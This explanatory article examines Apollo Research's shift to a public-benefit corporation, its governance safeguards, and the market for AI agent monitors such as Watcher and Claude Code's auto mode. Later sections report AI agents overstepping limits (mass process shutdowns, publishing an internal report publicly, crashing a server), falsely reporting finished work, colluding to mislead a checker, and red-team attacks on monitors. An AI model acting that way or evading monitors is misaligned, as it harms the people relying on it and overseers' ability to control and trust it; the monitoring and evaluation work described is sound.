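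The charity keeps its unspent grants after the sale and still has to use them as the donors specified. A charity that has sold its main activity can find new work, or give its money to another charity and close. It may also share staff and intellectual property with the company under a transitional agreement.

Apollo gave three examples of what its nonprofit might spend the remaining funds on: building up the field of evaluations, the science of scheming, and governance to prevent a loss of control over AI. The new company works in all three areas, so the nonprofit could consider funding it. A charity may pay a company to do charitable work, but this would again raise concerns about private benefit, and directors with a stake in the company should not make the decision. Apollo has not said whether its nonprofit will fund the company, or whether the donors who still support some of its work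 will give to the company directly, in which case their gifts would not be tax-deductible.

### What donors and attorneys general can do

Donors to a charity have no claim on the company's shares or profits. Open Philanthropy recommended about $3.7 million for Apollo across two grants. Without a special agreement, those grants give it no stake in the new company.

Donors can object if the charity breaks the terms of a gift. According to its accounts, Rethink Priorities might have to return money if it does not meet a donor's restrictions. It returned $400,000 to contributors in 2024 and $1.7 million in 2023, though the accounts do not list the projects the money was for. But a donor has little ground to object once the charity has spent the grant as agreed, even if a company later profits from the work.

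A donor who wants more has to arrange it in advance. The grant agreement could require repayment if the project becomes a company, or it could turn the grant into shares, as Hobbhahn has proposed for new projects. Donors can only arrange this if they know that a conversion is possible. Apollo says that it was open with foundations about this throughout. The launch announcement on its website, Apollo Research (2023), doesn't mention a for-profit option, but the longer version it posted on a forum does. Large foundations probably heard about the possibility in conversation, but a small donor who read only the website could have missed it.

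Donors who think a charity sold its research too cheaply usually can't sue, but they can complain to the state attorney general, who is responsible for protecting charitable assets. Santos and colleagues explain that a charity may need to notify the attorney general and get approval before it transfers a substantial portion of its assets to a for-profit. This can apply in the state where the charity was formed and in any state where it has significant operations. They advise approaching the attorney general early, while the terms are still in outline. A dissatisfied attorney general can press for changes, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did before OpenAI restructured.

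Whether Apollo's sale needed this kind of review depends on which charity was the seller. Apollo's research may have been too small a part of Rethink Priorities' assets to require it, but could have been most of what the Foundation owned. Apollo has not said whether it or the charity contacted an attorney general. If either wrote to one, the letters may be public under state records laws, and a records request might reveal the price.

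## What binds a public-benefit corporation to its purpose

Attorneys general oversee charities, and that oversight mostly does not extend to other organizations. A company that buys a charity's research may adopt the same mission, but its directors and shareholders decide how seriously to take it. Their freedom to decide depends partly on the law where the company is incorporated and partly on what the founders wrote into its charter.

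Luthien is a Delaware company. Apollo did not say in its announcement where its PBC is incorporated. Under Apollo Research's *Terms of Service*, Watcher's customers sign a contract with Apollo Research AI Ltd, a company registered in England and Wales, and English law governs that contract. British company law has no form called a public-benefit corporation, so the PBC is probably a separate American company in the same group. It is most likely in Delaware, where most American start-ups that raise venture capital incorporate. If it is incorporated there, anyone can order a copy of its charter from the state for a fee.

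### The duty to balance

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter, but it doesn't set weights for them. The benefit can be almost anything that helps someone other than the shareholders, from art to medicine, including reducing a harm.

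The founders' wording of the charter therefore matters a good deal. Apollo's stated mission is to reduce extreme risks from frontier AI, but it has not published its charter. If the charter uses those words, directors who moved staff from research on scheming to preventing customers' accidents would at least have to explain the change. If the charter's stated purpose is instead the safer use of AI, every sale of Watcher would count towards the public benefit, and the directors could move the staff without appearing to give up any of that purpose.

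Even a strictly worded purpose leaves directors a lot of discretion. Delaware law accepts a balancing decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Suppose a board can afford either a year of research on deception or five salespeople. If the directors read a memo about both options and debate them for an hour, a court would almost certainly let either choice stand.

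Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a founder whose wealth depends on sales can vote on how to balance sales against the mission. Directors also run little risk of having to pay for getting that balance wrong. A Delaware company may excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. For this purpose, a failure to balance counts as neither unless the director had a conflict of interest. Before 2020, a public-benefit corporation had to write that protection into its charter, as the Delaware law firm Potter Anderson explained in *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). Directors now have it unless the charter removes it.

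### Who can enforce the duty

The public that a PBC is meant to benefit cannot sue to enforce the balance. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to people just because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. If Apollo abandoned its research on scheming and a scheming AI system later caused serious harm, the victims could not sue Apollo's directors for neglecting the public benefit. TIME made the same point about Anthropic, also a PBC, and quoted a description of the form as "a flexibility, not a mandate".

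Only shareholders can bring such a case, and together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary Delaware company face no minimum, according to H2O, a collection of free legal textbooks. In a start-up worth $50 million, 2% would cost $1 million, and an outsider could not simply buy the shares, because private companies usually control who may own them.

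In a young company, the shareholders with 2% are mostly founders and investors. Founders are unlikely to sue a board they sit on. An investor might sue, but could just as well complain that the directors had neglected profit, since directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests. A foundation with a stake would be a more plausible defender of the mission. Hobbhahn's proposal to let grants turn into shares would give some foundations such a stake, though he proposed it for other reasons.

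At least every two years, the board must send shareholders a statement of the company's public-benefit objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and the board's assessment of it. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so it can choose ones that are easy to meet. The law does not require the board to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, but a company's charter or bylaws can require both. Apollo has not said whether its charter or bylaws do. Apollo wants evaluators to publish their assessments of AI developers, so publishing its own statement would be a natural step.

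### How a company can drop its public benefit

When Delaware introduced the PBC in 2013, a company needed the approval of 90% of the shares in every class to become one or to stop being one. The state lowered this to two-thirds in 2015. Since July 2020, either change has required only a majority of the shares entitled to vote, according to Potter Anderson, and the same majority can approve a merger that turns the company into an ordinary one. The board must first propose the change, and unvoted shares count against it.

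Delaware made it easier for companies to give up public-benefit corporation (PBC) status partly to encourage more of them to adopt it. According to the law firm Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), some companies had avoided the form because they feared investors would dislike limits on how they could sell. The change is reasonable if the aim is to have more PBCs, but it usually lets a buyer who acquires most of a safety company's voting shares remove its public-benefit purpose as well.

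Founders can close much of this gap through the charter, which may require a larger majority. It could also require the consent of someone who holds a particular class of shares but has no financial stake. Neither Apollo nor Luthien has announced such a rule.

### Apollo's mission seats

Apollo Research has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", a safeguard the statute does not require. These directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and their mandate lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts how AI will develop. The board had three seats when Apollo announced this in January 2026, so there will be a second mission director only if the board grows to six.

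Mission directors will therefore always be a minority, with one vote of three, one of five or two of six, and will need other directors' support to win a vote. The table shows how many other directors they need, assuming that every director has one vote, everyone votes, and a proposal needs more than half the votes to pass.

| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Allies needed to block a proposal | Allies needed to pass one |
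|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Kokotajlo has the most influence on the present three-member board, where he casts the deciding vote when the other two disagree. He would have the least influence on a board of five, and Apollo could stop at five and never create the second mission seat. It could also expand beyond six members without adding a third mission seat.

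A veto in the charter would matter more than an extra vote, because a single mission director could stop the company from dropping its public benefit, selling itself or closing its research team. Apollo has not announced a veto or published the text of the mandate. Apollo's description of the mandate suggests that mission directors may put the mission first but do not have to. Delaware law already lets every PBC director give the mission a great deal of weight, so it is hard to tell what the mandate adds.

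Apollo also has not explained who chooses the mission directors, who decides whether they are independent, or who can remove them. By default, holders of a majority of a Delaware company's voting shares can remove a director at any time without giving a reason. If Apollo kept that rule, those shareholders could remove Kokotajlo for doing the job Apollo appointed him to do.

Kokotajlo has some influence as a director even when he is outvoted. He is entitled to see the company's plans and accounts, can make the other directors defend a decision to him, and can resign if they ignore him. A well-known critic of AI developers who resigned from a safety company would attract attention, even if his duty of confidentiality kept him from explaining exactly why. Threatening to resign works best at a company whose business depends on trust, as Apollo's does, but he can't do it often.

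Apollo Research said in January that it was still working on further safeguards. It had not announced any on its blog by 1 October 2026.

### Luthien's seven votes a share

Luthien relies on its founders to keep it to its purpose. They hold a special class of shares that carry seven votes each, which Luthien says will protect the mission through early rounds of investment.

If the founders own a fraction *s* of all the shares, they have 7*s* votes for every 1 − *s* votes that everyone else has. Assuming that all other shares carry one vote, their share of the total is:

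founders' share of the vote = 7*s* ÷ (7*s* + 1 − *s*)

With 40% of the shares, the founders have 2.8 ÷ 3.4, or about 82% of the votes. They keep a majority as long as 7*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, which means they must own more than 12.5% of the company. Suppose they start with all the shares and sell new investors 20% of the company in each round. After nine rounds they would own 13.4% and still have 52% of the votes. Shares for staff would dilute them faster, and investors often negotiate a separate vote on major decisions, which the formula leaves out.

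The founders can therefore refuse an investor who wants Luthien to drop its safety work for something more profitable. But they can also drop it themselves, because removing the public benefit takes a majority of the votes, which they have. A two-thirds requirement in the charter would not stop them, because any holding above 22.2% of the shares gives them more than two-thirds of the votes. So the special shares protect the mission only as long as the founders keep to it.

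Founders may abandon a mission without noticing. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn argues that safety companies need founders who care about the mission, because commercial pressure will otherwise pull the companies into more profitable work. He also worries about his own motivated reasoning, and writes that for almost every decision that trades safety for profit, someone can argue that it will be better for safety in the long run. For example, a company might sell tests that help developers make their models more capable, on the grounds that the income will pay for safety research. Founders with 82% of the votes can act on such an argument without persuading other shareholders.

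The founders might also disagree. If two founders each own 20% of the company, each has about 41% of the votes and the other shareholders have about 18%. Either founder could then win a vote with the other shareholders' support, which would give investors a say in a dispute about the mission.

As an outside check, Luthien's charter provides for a director elected by a separate "Mission Guardian Entity", which Luthien compares to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But that trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, while Luthien describes only one such director. Luthien has put off the appointment, with no deadline, so that the structure can change as the company grows. Both founders have signed pledges to the mission, but Luthien does not say who could enforce them.

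The founders have the least to lose from appointing an outside director now, while little money is at stake. Waiting is understandable for such a small company, which may not know what it will be selling in a year, but later the founders may have investors to persuade and a profitable product that the director might question.

### OpenAI's stricter terms

OpenAI is far larger than either company, but it shows that a PBC's charter can bind directors much more tightly. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. The most important is that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Under the usual duty to balance, a board could release a model despite its dangers because a delay would cost shareholders too much, but OpenAI's directors are not supposed to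 consider that cost.

The settlement also gave a safety committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation the power to halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The foundation appoints every director, but other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12-month period by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a group of critics who had opposed OpenAI's original plan, still thought the outcome betrayed the charitable mission but called it a substantial improvement.

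The attorneys general can enforce these terms, and they oversee the foundation because it is a charity. OpenAI must also report publicly on its progress every year and give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before changing its mission. A typical PBC has none of these obligations. OpenAI accepted them because its charity controlled the business, which gave the attorneys general leverage. They would have had much less leverage over Apollo, whose charity owned far less.

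Even so, the critics objected from the start that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people meant to supervise the company were mostly supervising themselves. They also objected that the foundation will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which rewards it for favouring speed. A charity that takes shares when it sells its research, as Ought did, has a similar but weaker incentive.

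Nearly a year later, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed 20 commitments in the settlement. It rated five as met, eight as presumably met and three as "potentially noncompliant". The rest were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The potentially noncompliant commitments included the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. The charter contains this rule, but the critics doubted that the company was following it, mainly because of the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

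The critics' evidence is that OpenAI had several warnings. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an ongoing test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning had not been running on the tests involved. The critics do not know whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier problems.

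Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI also paused some work on its Astra model when the model approached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks.

The rule restricts the reasons the directors may act on, and outsiders can't see their reasons, so none of this settles whether they broke it. The company's employees made many of the decisions that led to the break-in, and they could have been careless even if every director cared only about the mission. Board minutes would be better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't released them or the contract that sets out the committee's powers. The attorneys general are in a better position to ask for these documents.

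The critics have a stronger case about the committee's resources. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The power to halt releases is much less useful if members don't hear about a problem in time. A mission director at a small company faces the same difficulty, because they will usually depend on the chief executive for information.

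The critics also complained that OpenAI had not yet chosen a second director to serve only on the foundation's board, which it had to do by late October. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the three directors who approved Ought's sale. The foundation announced that he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, which appears to meet the requirement, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. He is also an adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests OpenAI's models. He will take no part in any model evaluations there or in anything else involving OpenAI.

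A safety company could adopt OpenAI's rule voluntarily. Apollo's charter, for instance, could forbid directors to consider lost sales when deciding whether to publish an unfavourable finding about a client's model. Outsiders would struggle to check that the directors obeyed, but a director who wanted to publish would have a much stronger argument.

### Whether an ordinary company could do as much

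Founders don't need a PBC for most of these safeguards. An ordinary company can give an outsider a seat on its board, and Meta and Alphabet both give their founders extra votes. Courts rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions, so directors can usually spend money on safety research and justify it as an investment in the company's reputation. As with a PBC, the public cannot sue an ordinary company's directors for neglecting a mission. Early investors may not care whether a start-up is a PBC, as someone at one such company believed, possibly because PBC status requires so little of them.

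The difference between a public-benefit corporation and an ordinary company appears when the mission clearly costs shareholders money. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled on a dispute between eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified-advertising site craigslist, and the two men who controlled the site, who wanted to preserve it as a community service and had adopted defences against eBay. The judge struck down some of these defences, holding that directors who choose a for-profit company must promote its value for the benefit of its stockholders. Potter Anderson takes this line of cases to mean that an ordinary company's directors may consider other people's interests only if that also serves shareholders in the long run.

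The craigslist directors had most of the votes and still lost in court, so founders' control alone might not protect a safety company that openly put its mission ahead of profit. Suppose its most profitable option was to adapt its monitor to help developers build more capable models. The directors of an ordinary company could refuse by arguing that the work would damage its reputation and eventually its profits. If they admitted that the work would be very profitable and that they were refusing because it was dangerous, a shareholder could use the admission against them, whereas a PBC's directors could openly give the danger as their reason.

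A PBC's directors probably also have more freedom when someone wants to buy the company. Directors who sell an ordinary Delaware company for cash generally have to seek the best price. A PBC's directors can weigh what the buyer would do with the research, and might accept a lower offer from a buyer who promised to continue it. The shareholders would still have to approve the sale and could reject that offer.

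## The monitoring products and who buys them

Apollo's directors will face hard choices between profit and the mission only if Watcher makes money. Apollo has explained in some detail how Watcher works but has published almost nothing about who pays for it. Watcher has many competitors, including free controls that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their coding agents.

### What a buyer gets

Watcher has one part for programmers and another for security staff. Programmers use Watcher Live, which runs on their own computers and allows each action the agent proposes, refuses it, or asks the programmer to decide. After a refusal, the agent receives the reasons and can look for a safer way to do the job. Security staff use Watcher Analyzer, a website where they can see which sessions across the organisation went wrong and read the full transcripts. They also set rules for everyone and can lock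 those rules so that individual programmers can't loosen them, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a guide for teams.

A coding agent can take hundreds of actions in a session, and it has to wait while Watcher checks a proposed action. Watcher therefore handles routine cases with simple rules, sends the rest to a small, fast AI model, and uses a more capable model only for actions that still look risky. The models judge each action in context, because deleting a folder may be what the programmer asked for or may destroy a colleague's work. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* puts the cost of the checks at 3–5% of the cost of running the agents. For a firm that spends $1 million a year on agents, that is $30,000–50,000, before any fee to Apollo.

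Some failures are visible only over a longer stretch of work, such as an agent drifting from its task or reporting that it has finished without testing the result. Watcher checks for these by periodically reviewing the session. The agent doesn't have to wait for this check, so Watcher can use a slower, more capable model.

A monitor has to read much of what the agent reads, including confidential code. A firm can let Apollo host Watcher and store the records, or it can host Watcher on its own servers, which takes more work but gives the firm more control over its data.

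### From launch to "trillions" of tokens

Apollo Research launched Watcher on 17 February 2026 in partnership with Tailscale, a networking software company. Tailscale's gateway, Aperture, records what a firm's AI agents do, and Watcher checks those records for more than twenty kinds of failure. At launch, Watcher could flag a harmful action but not stop it. Apollo said it planned to add blocking, offered early access on request, and invited firms to become development partners.

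Apollo called the partnership strategic, but it was not exclusive. SiliconANGLE (2026) named Apollo as one of several companies working with Tailscale on Aperture. In April, Tailscale added Highflame as a partner, which also assesses the risks of agent activity, according to TechIntelPro's *Highflame and Tailscale Partner to Secure AI Agents at Network Layer* (2026).

By mid-August, Watcher could block actions, and anyone could install a free version without talking to Apollo. The free version uses Apollo's servers to check the agent's actions, so each user probably costs Apollo money. Apollo described Watcher as free "during alpha", while it was an early test version. Companies that want the enterprise version have to book a call, and Apollo does not publish its price. Agent Approve (2026) has one of the few public prices in this market, charging $14.99 a month for an app that lets a programmer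 approve an agent's commands from a phone or watch. That price is a poor guide to what a large firm would pay for Watcher.

In early December, Apollo Research claimed on its home page that Watcher was monitoring "trillions of agent tokens a month". Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models read and write. An agent may reread much of its session at every step, and each rereading can add to the count. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps in a session and reads 100,000 tokens at each. The session uses 20 million tokens, so 50,000 such sessions use a trillion. A programmer who runs five sessions on each of 20 working days runs 100 sessions a month, so 500 programmers would reach a trillion tokens. On these invented figures, a few large customers could account for Apollo's claim. Apollo would need far more customers if it counts only new text, but it has not explained how it counts.

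The rival security company Codenotary reported in July that its monitor, AgentMon, was handling more than 5 million agent interactions a day, according to Help Net Security's *Codenotary launches AI security platform that learns from AI agent behavior* (2026). If each interaction also involved 100,000 tokens, the total would be 15 trillion tokens a month. The two companies may count very differently, so these figures don't show which is larger.

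Apollo describes its customers as multinational enterprises and fast-growing companies that build agents, but it doesn't name any of them. On its home page, two senior figures at OpenAI and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, praise Apollo's research, but none of them mentions Watcher. Apollo said that "many organizations" were using the product in a recruitment notice for engineers, including one to work directly with customers. It has not published revenue figures, so outsiders can't tell how many of these organisations pay.

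### Why firms want a monitor

Companies that sell monitors often cite the July break-in at Hugging Face. An executive at DeepKeep, one of Apollo's competitors, used it to argue that firms must watch every action their agents take, according to Help Net Security's *DeepKeep’s AI Lens flags coding agent data leaks and routes destructive commands* (2026). But the break-in involved a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, which is very different from an ordinary firm's agent updating its billing software.

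Anthropic's own experience is closer to what a customer might face. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that Claude Code's built-in monitor stopped inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. Another time, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic was promoting its monitor when it published these accounts, but it had little reason to invent failures by its own agent.

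Coding agents already asked the programmer for permission before doing anything risky, but people stop reading the requests. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of them, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. It also paid for a study in which 1,053 testers worked on a coding task and received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary ones. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

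Programmers therefore have their own reason to want a monitor, since it spares them most of the questions. Security staff have reason to want one because they often don't know which agents their colleagues are using. BlueFlag Security reported that 83% of organisations run coding agents that nobody formally approved, according to Help Net Security's *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities* (2026). BlueFlag sells a product that finds such agents, so it benefits from a high number.

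Hobbhahn compares a coding agent to an employee who could turn against the company. In ODSC's *Marius Hobbhahn on AI Coding Agents, Insider Risk, and Real-Time Control*, he imagines replacing the model behind a firm's agent with an equally capable one that would try to destroy the firm. He thinks it would need only a few hours and the access the firm had already given the agent. His thought experiment also supports giving agents less access. Tailscale's chief executive, Avery Pennarun, takes roughly that view. He told Inc. Russia that agents pose no fundamentally new security problem, and that firms should control them on the same principles as ordinary users' network access.

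### The controls built into coding agents

Anthropic launched its monitor, auto mode, on 24 March 2026 (software blogger Simon Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). A separate model reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex about a month later (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). Codex works inside a sandbox, an enclosed area with limited access to files and the network. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it (OpenAI, *Auto-review*).

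On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's plans for individuals and small teams. Anthropic had also stopped charging those customers for the extra checks. So programmers were getting Watcher's main competitor without installing anything at about the time Apollo began offering a free version of Watcher. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan still had to turn auto mode on, though Anthropic intended to make it the default for them too. Anthropic names Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro among the customers that use auto mode.

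Apollo calls the built-in monitors good products and presents Watcher as an additional layer. With Watcher, a firm that uses both Claude Code and Codex can write one set of rules for both, and its security staff can see all sessions in one place. Watcher can also combine models from different companies. Apollo argues that this matters because a monitor built on the same company's models as the agent may share the agent's blind spots.

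Apollo also argues that programmers control the built-in monitors, while security staff control Watcher. This argument is weaker because Anthropic's customers can control auto mode through central settings. Garner Health used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Customers can also write their own rules about what auto mode must never allow.

Watcher is most useful to a firm that runs agents from several developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to build good monitors for each other's products. A firm that uses only Claude Code would pay mostly for better records and a second opinion.

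### How the built-in controls overtook Luthien

Luthien makes a free, open-source program called Luthien Proxy, which sits between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers. It records every request and reply, and can change or block them according to the user's rules. It can also use a separate model to check whether Claude followed those rules. Luthien promotes it largely as a way to fix everyday annoyances. One user, a start-up's chief technology officer, complained of having to correct the same software-installation mistake several times a day.

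By February 2026, Luthien had interviewed nine developers, listed 65 potential users, and begun early talks about a pilot with Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy that was very cautious about confidential data. Luthien had no data on how well its product caught misbehaviour or whether people kept using it.

Dhyani left the project around the middle of the year. Dhyani's *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use* gives several reasons. Luthien had chosen to work at the connection to the AI model so that one tool could cover many applications. Then Claude Code became so popular that covering many applications mattered much less, and a tool inside Claude Code could monitor more of the agent's activity. Anthropic and OpenAI also added their own controls, which dealt with many of the problems Luthien had set out to solve. Finally, Anthropic restricted the use of its subscriptions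 through outside software, so Luthien could not promise customers that using its product wouldn't get their accounts suspended.

The nonprofit had spent about $164,000 on the project, mostly on salaries. Luthien's PBC, which investors funded separately, still maintains the product under its other founder, Scott Wofford. When first seeking donations, Dhyani had feared that users would not find the tools worth their cost, which is close to what happened.

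Watcher avoids some of Luthien's problems because it connects to Claude Code and Codex through hooks, the points where those products let outside software intervene. It can therefore monitor more of the agent's work and doesn't have to relay the traffic between the agent and the model. But Apollo still depends on Anthropic and OpenAI to keep those hooks available.

### Competition from security companies

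Apollo also competes with established security software companies. Sysdig, which has protected cloud systems for a decade, released a monitor for AI agents in November. It can allow an action, hold it for approval or block it, and it works with Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026). It also monitors the core of the operating system. Sysdig found that about seven processes run on the machine for every action an agent logs, so the log alone is an incomplete record.

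In August, HiddenLayer (2026) announced a monitor for coding agents that can also remove sensitive information before the agent's model reads it. DeepKeep's product, which followed in October, closely resembles Watcher. It checks actions before they run, sends destructive commands to a person for approval, and keeps a record of every session.

New companies are entering the market too. By September, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had funded 106 companies connected with monitoring AI agents, according to Inc. Russia. JetStream, run by veterans of the security firms CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, raised $34 million to help businesses keep track of the AI they use, Fortune (2026) reported. In November, Codenotary released AgentMon Live, a free, open-source tool that watches Claude Code for unfinished work and wasted tokens, according to *AgentMon Live* (2026) from FOSS Force, which Codenotary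 sponsors.

| Product | Company | Works with | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher | Apollo Research | Claude Code and Codex; other agents need extra setup | Free version; enterprise price not public |
| Auto mode | Anthropic | Claude Code | No extra charge on most non-enterprise plans |
| Luthien Proxy | Luthien | Claude Code | Free |
| AI Defense | Sysdig | Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor | Not stated at launch |
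| AI Lens for Developers | DeepKeep | Claude Code and Cursor | Not stated at launch |
| AgentMon Live | Codenotary | Claude Code | Free |

An established security company has an advantage regardless of how good its monitor is, because its customers have already checked its security and signed a contract. Adding a product to that contract is usually easier than approving a new supplier, especially one whose software will read their confidential code, so Apollo needs to offer something these companies can't.

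### What a safety group claims to add

Apollo says Watcher is one of the few security products that also look for deception, false claims of finished work, attempts to weaken oversight, and agents exceeding their instructions. Most failures today leave a system in a state the user didn't want, such as a deleted database. Apollo expects that as agents work for longer on their own, more failures will involve agents no longer doing what the user intended. It has spent years testing models for this kind of behaviour, and Sysdig and DeepKeep don't claim similar experience in their announcements. But other products offer part of what Apollo does. AgentMon Live, for example, checks whether an agent that reports success has left any tests failing or out of date.

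Apollo reports that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures and raises false alarms on under 1% of harmless actions, based on tests with a synthetic dataset Apollo built. No independent test of Watcher appears to be public, which is common in the industry. Some competitors publish figures that are even less useful to buyers. Straiker advertises "over 98% accuracy" for its monitor, according to Help Net Security's *Straiker enables visibility and runtime protection for enterprise AI agents* (2026), but a monitor that approved everything would be 99.9% accurate if only one action in 1,000 were dangerous.

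A buyer could run its own test by inserting harmful actions into records of its agents' past sessions, then running Watcher and its competitors on the same records. It could base the actions on accidents it has had or fears. If Watcher caught 93 of 100 of these actions, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%, so telling a monitor that catches 93% from one that catches 89% would probably take several hundred examples.

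Buyers should also consider how often a monitor interrupts work. Apollo says that Watcher blocks fewer than one in 1,000 actions in everyday use. At a firm whose agents take 500,000 actions a day, that could mean nearly 500 blocked actions daily, some of which a programmer would have to deal with.

A monitor's test results also depend on how the agent behaves with the monitor turned off. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could hijack its agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average without auto mode, so the test mostly shows how well the models themselves resist attack and is very weak evidence of the monitor's effect.

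Apollo's work for Anthropic is a better example. Apollo attacked auto mode, told Anthropic about some of the attacks that worked, and kept others secret. After Anthropic made its fixes, Apollo tested auto mode again on the secret attacks. Auto mode caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Because Anthropic had never seen these attacks, it couldn't have tuned auto mode specifically to catch them. Apollo could ask another evaluator to test Watcher the same way and publish the results.

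Even a test like this would show little about whether Watcher catches deception. A buyer can plant a scripted lie in a session, but that may be easier to catch than a lie from a capable model that suspects another model is watching it. Willison raised this concern with Inc. Russia, and said that models had already worked together to mislead a system checking them. He would rather rely on detailed logs of network activity. Goodfire, one of the evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November, sells a product that looks for warning signs inside the model, where they are harder to fake. But a firm that rents Claude or GPT can't see inside the model. So a buyer can find out fairly quickly whether Watcher catches accidents, but has no good way to test it against a capable agent that is trying to deceive it, which is where Apollo's expertise should matter most.

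## Whether selling products helps or displaces safety research

Hobbhahn thinks a safety company should sell products only if the work that earns money also makes future AI safer. Otherwise, he accepts that selling them is a bad idea, because the company's new incentives will pull it away from more useful work. His main claims in *The case for AGI safety products* are that today's AI systems resemble the dangerous ones to come, that some problems customers pay to solve overlap with extreme risks, that automated safety research will need a lot of capital, and that firms that care only about profit would act too late.

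He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can automate safety research, for example by running a project that would take a human expert six months or more. He is less sure that his argument holds for systems far beyond that. He also leaves out theoretical research and most governance work, which rarely have paying customers, and he thinks the pressure to find them would do harm.

### The assumption that lessons carry over

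Hobbhahn expects the first AI that can do research by itself to be a scaled-up version of current systems. Developers would still train it on huge amounts of data, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. If he is right, many of today's safety tools should keep working, or at least take less time to adapt than to build from scratch. For instance, a monitor could still read an agent's code even if the agent's reasoning became impossible to follow.

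He calls this assumption "load-bearing" and says that anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on new theory should reject the case for products. He also says that if too little carries over to more capable systems, turning research into a product distracts more than it helps.

Some of Apollo Research's own findings give reason for doubt. Apollo tested models for simpler abilities that might come before scheming, and found that the results did little to predict how models would do in its fuller scheming tests. In May 2026, it made evaluations its second priority, behind research into what causes scheming, because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". According to Apollo's blog, Hobbhahn told the US Senate in September that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

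These doubts apply more to tests than to monitors, because a test has to predict how a model will behave later, while a monitor only has to detect a harmful action when it happens. A monitor will still fail if the agent hides its actions well enough.

Visible misbehaviour is becoming rarer in frontier models. In a July 2026 paper, Apollo Research asked whether the models are becoming aligned or just better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. It found that the reinforcement learning that developers use on their products makes models seek reward more. If models are mostly learning to please the grader, customers' records will contain fewer failures over time, and those that remain will be the hardest to spot. Apollo would then learn less from the records as the danger grew.

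Researchers could test part of the assumption that work on today's monitors carries over to future agents by keeping a monitor unchanged for a year, then running it on the next generation of agents alongside a new monitor built from scratch. Suppose the old monitor caught 90% of serious failures by the original agents. If it caught 85% of the new agents' serious failures and the new monitor caught 88%, most of the earlier work would have carried over, but if it caught only 50%, most of that work would not have.

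An experiment could test whether records of customers' accidents help developers detect deception by AI agents. Researchers could build two monitors that differ only in whether their developers could learn from those records, then run both on an agent trained to secretly sabotage its work. If the monitor built with the records caught more sabotage, that would be direct evidence that selling the product helps safety research.

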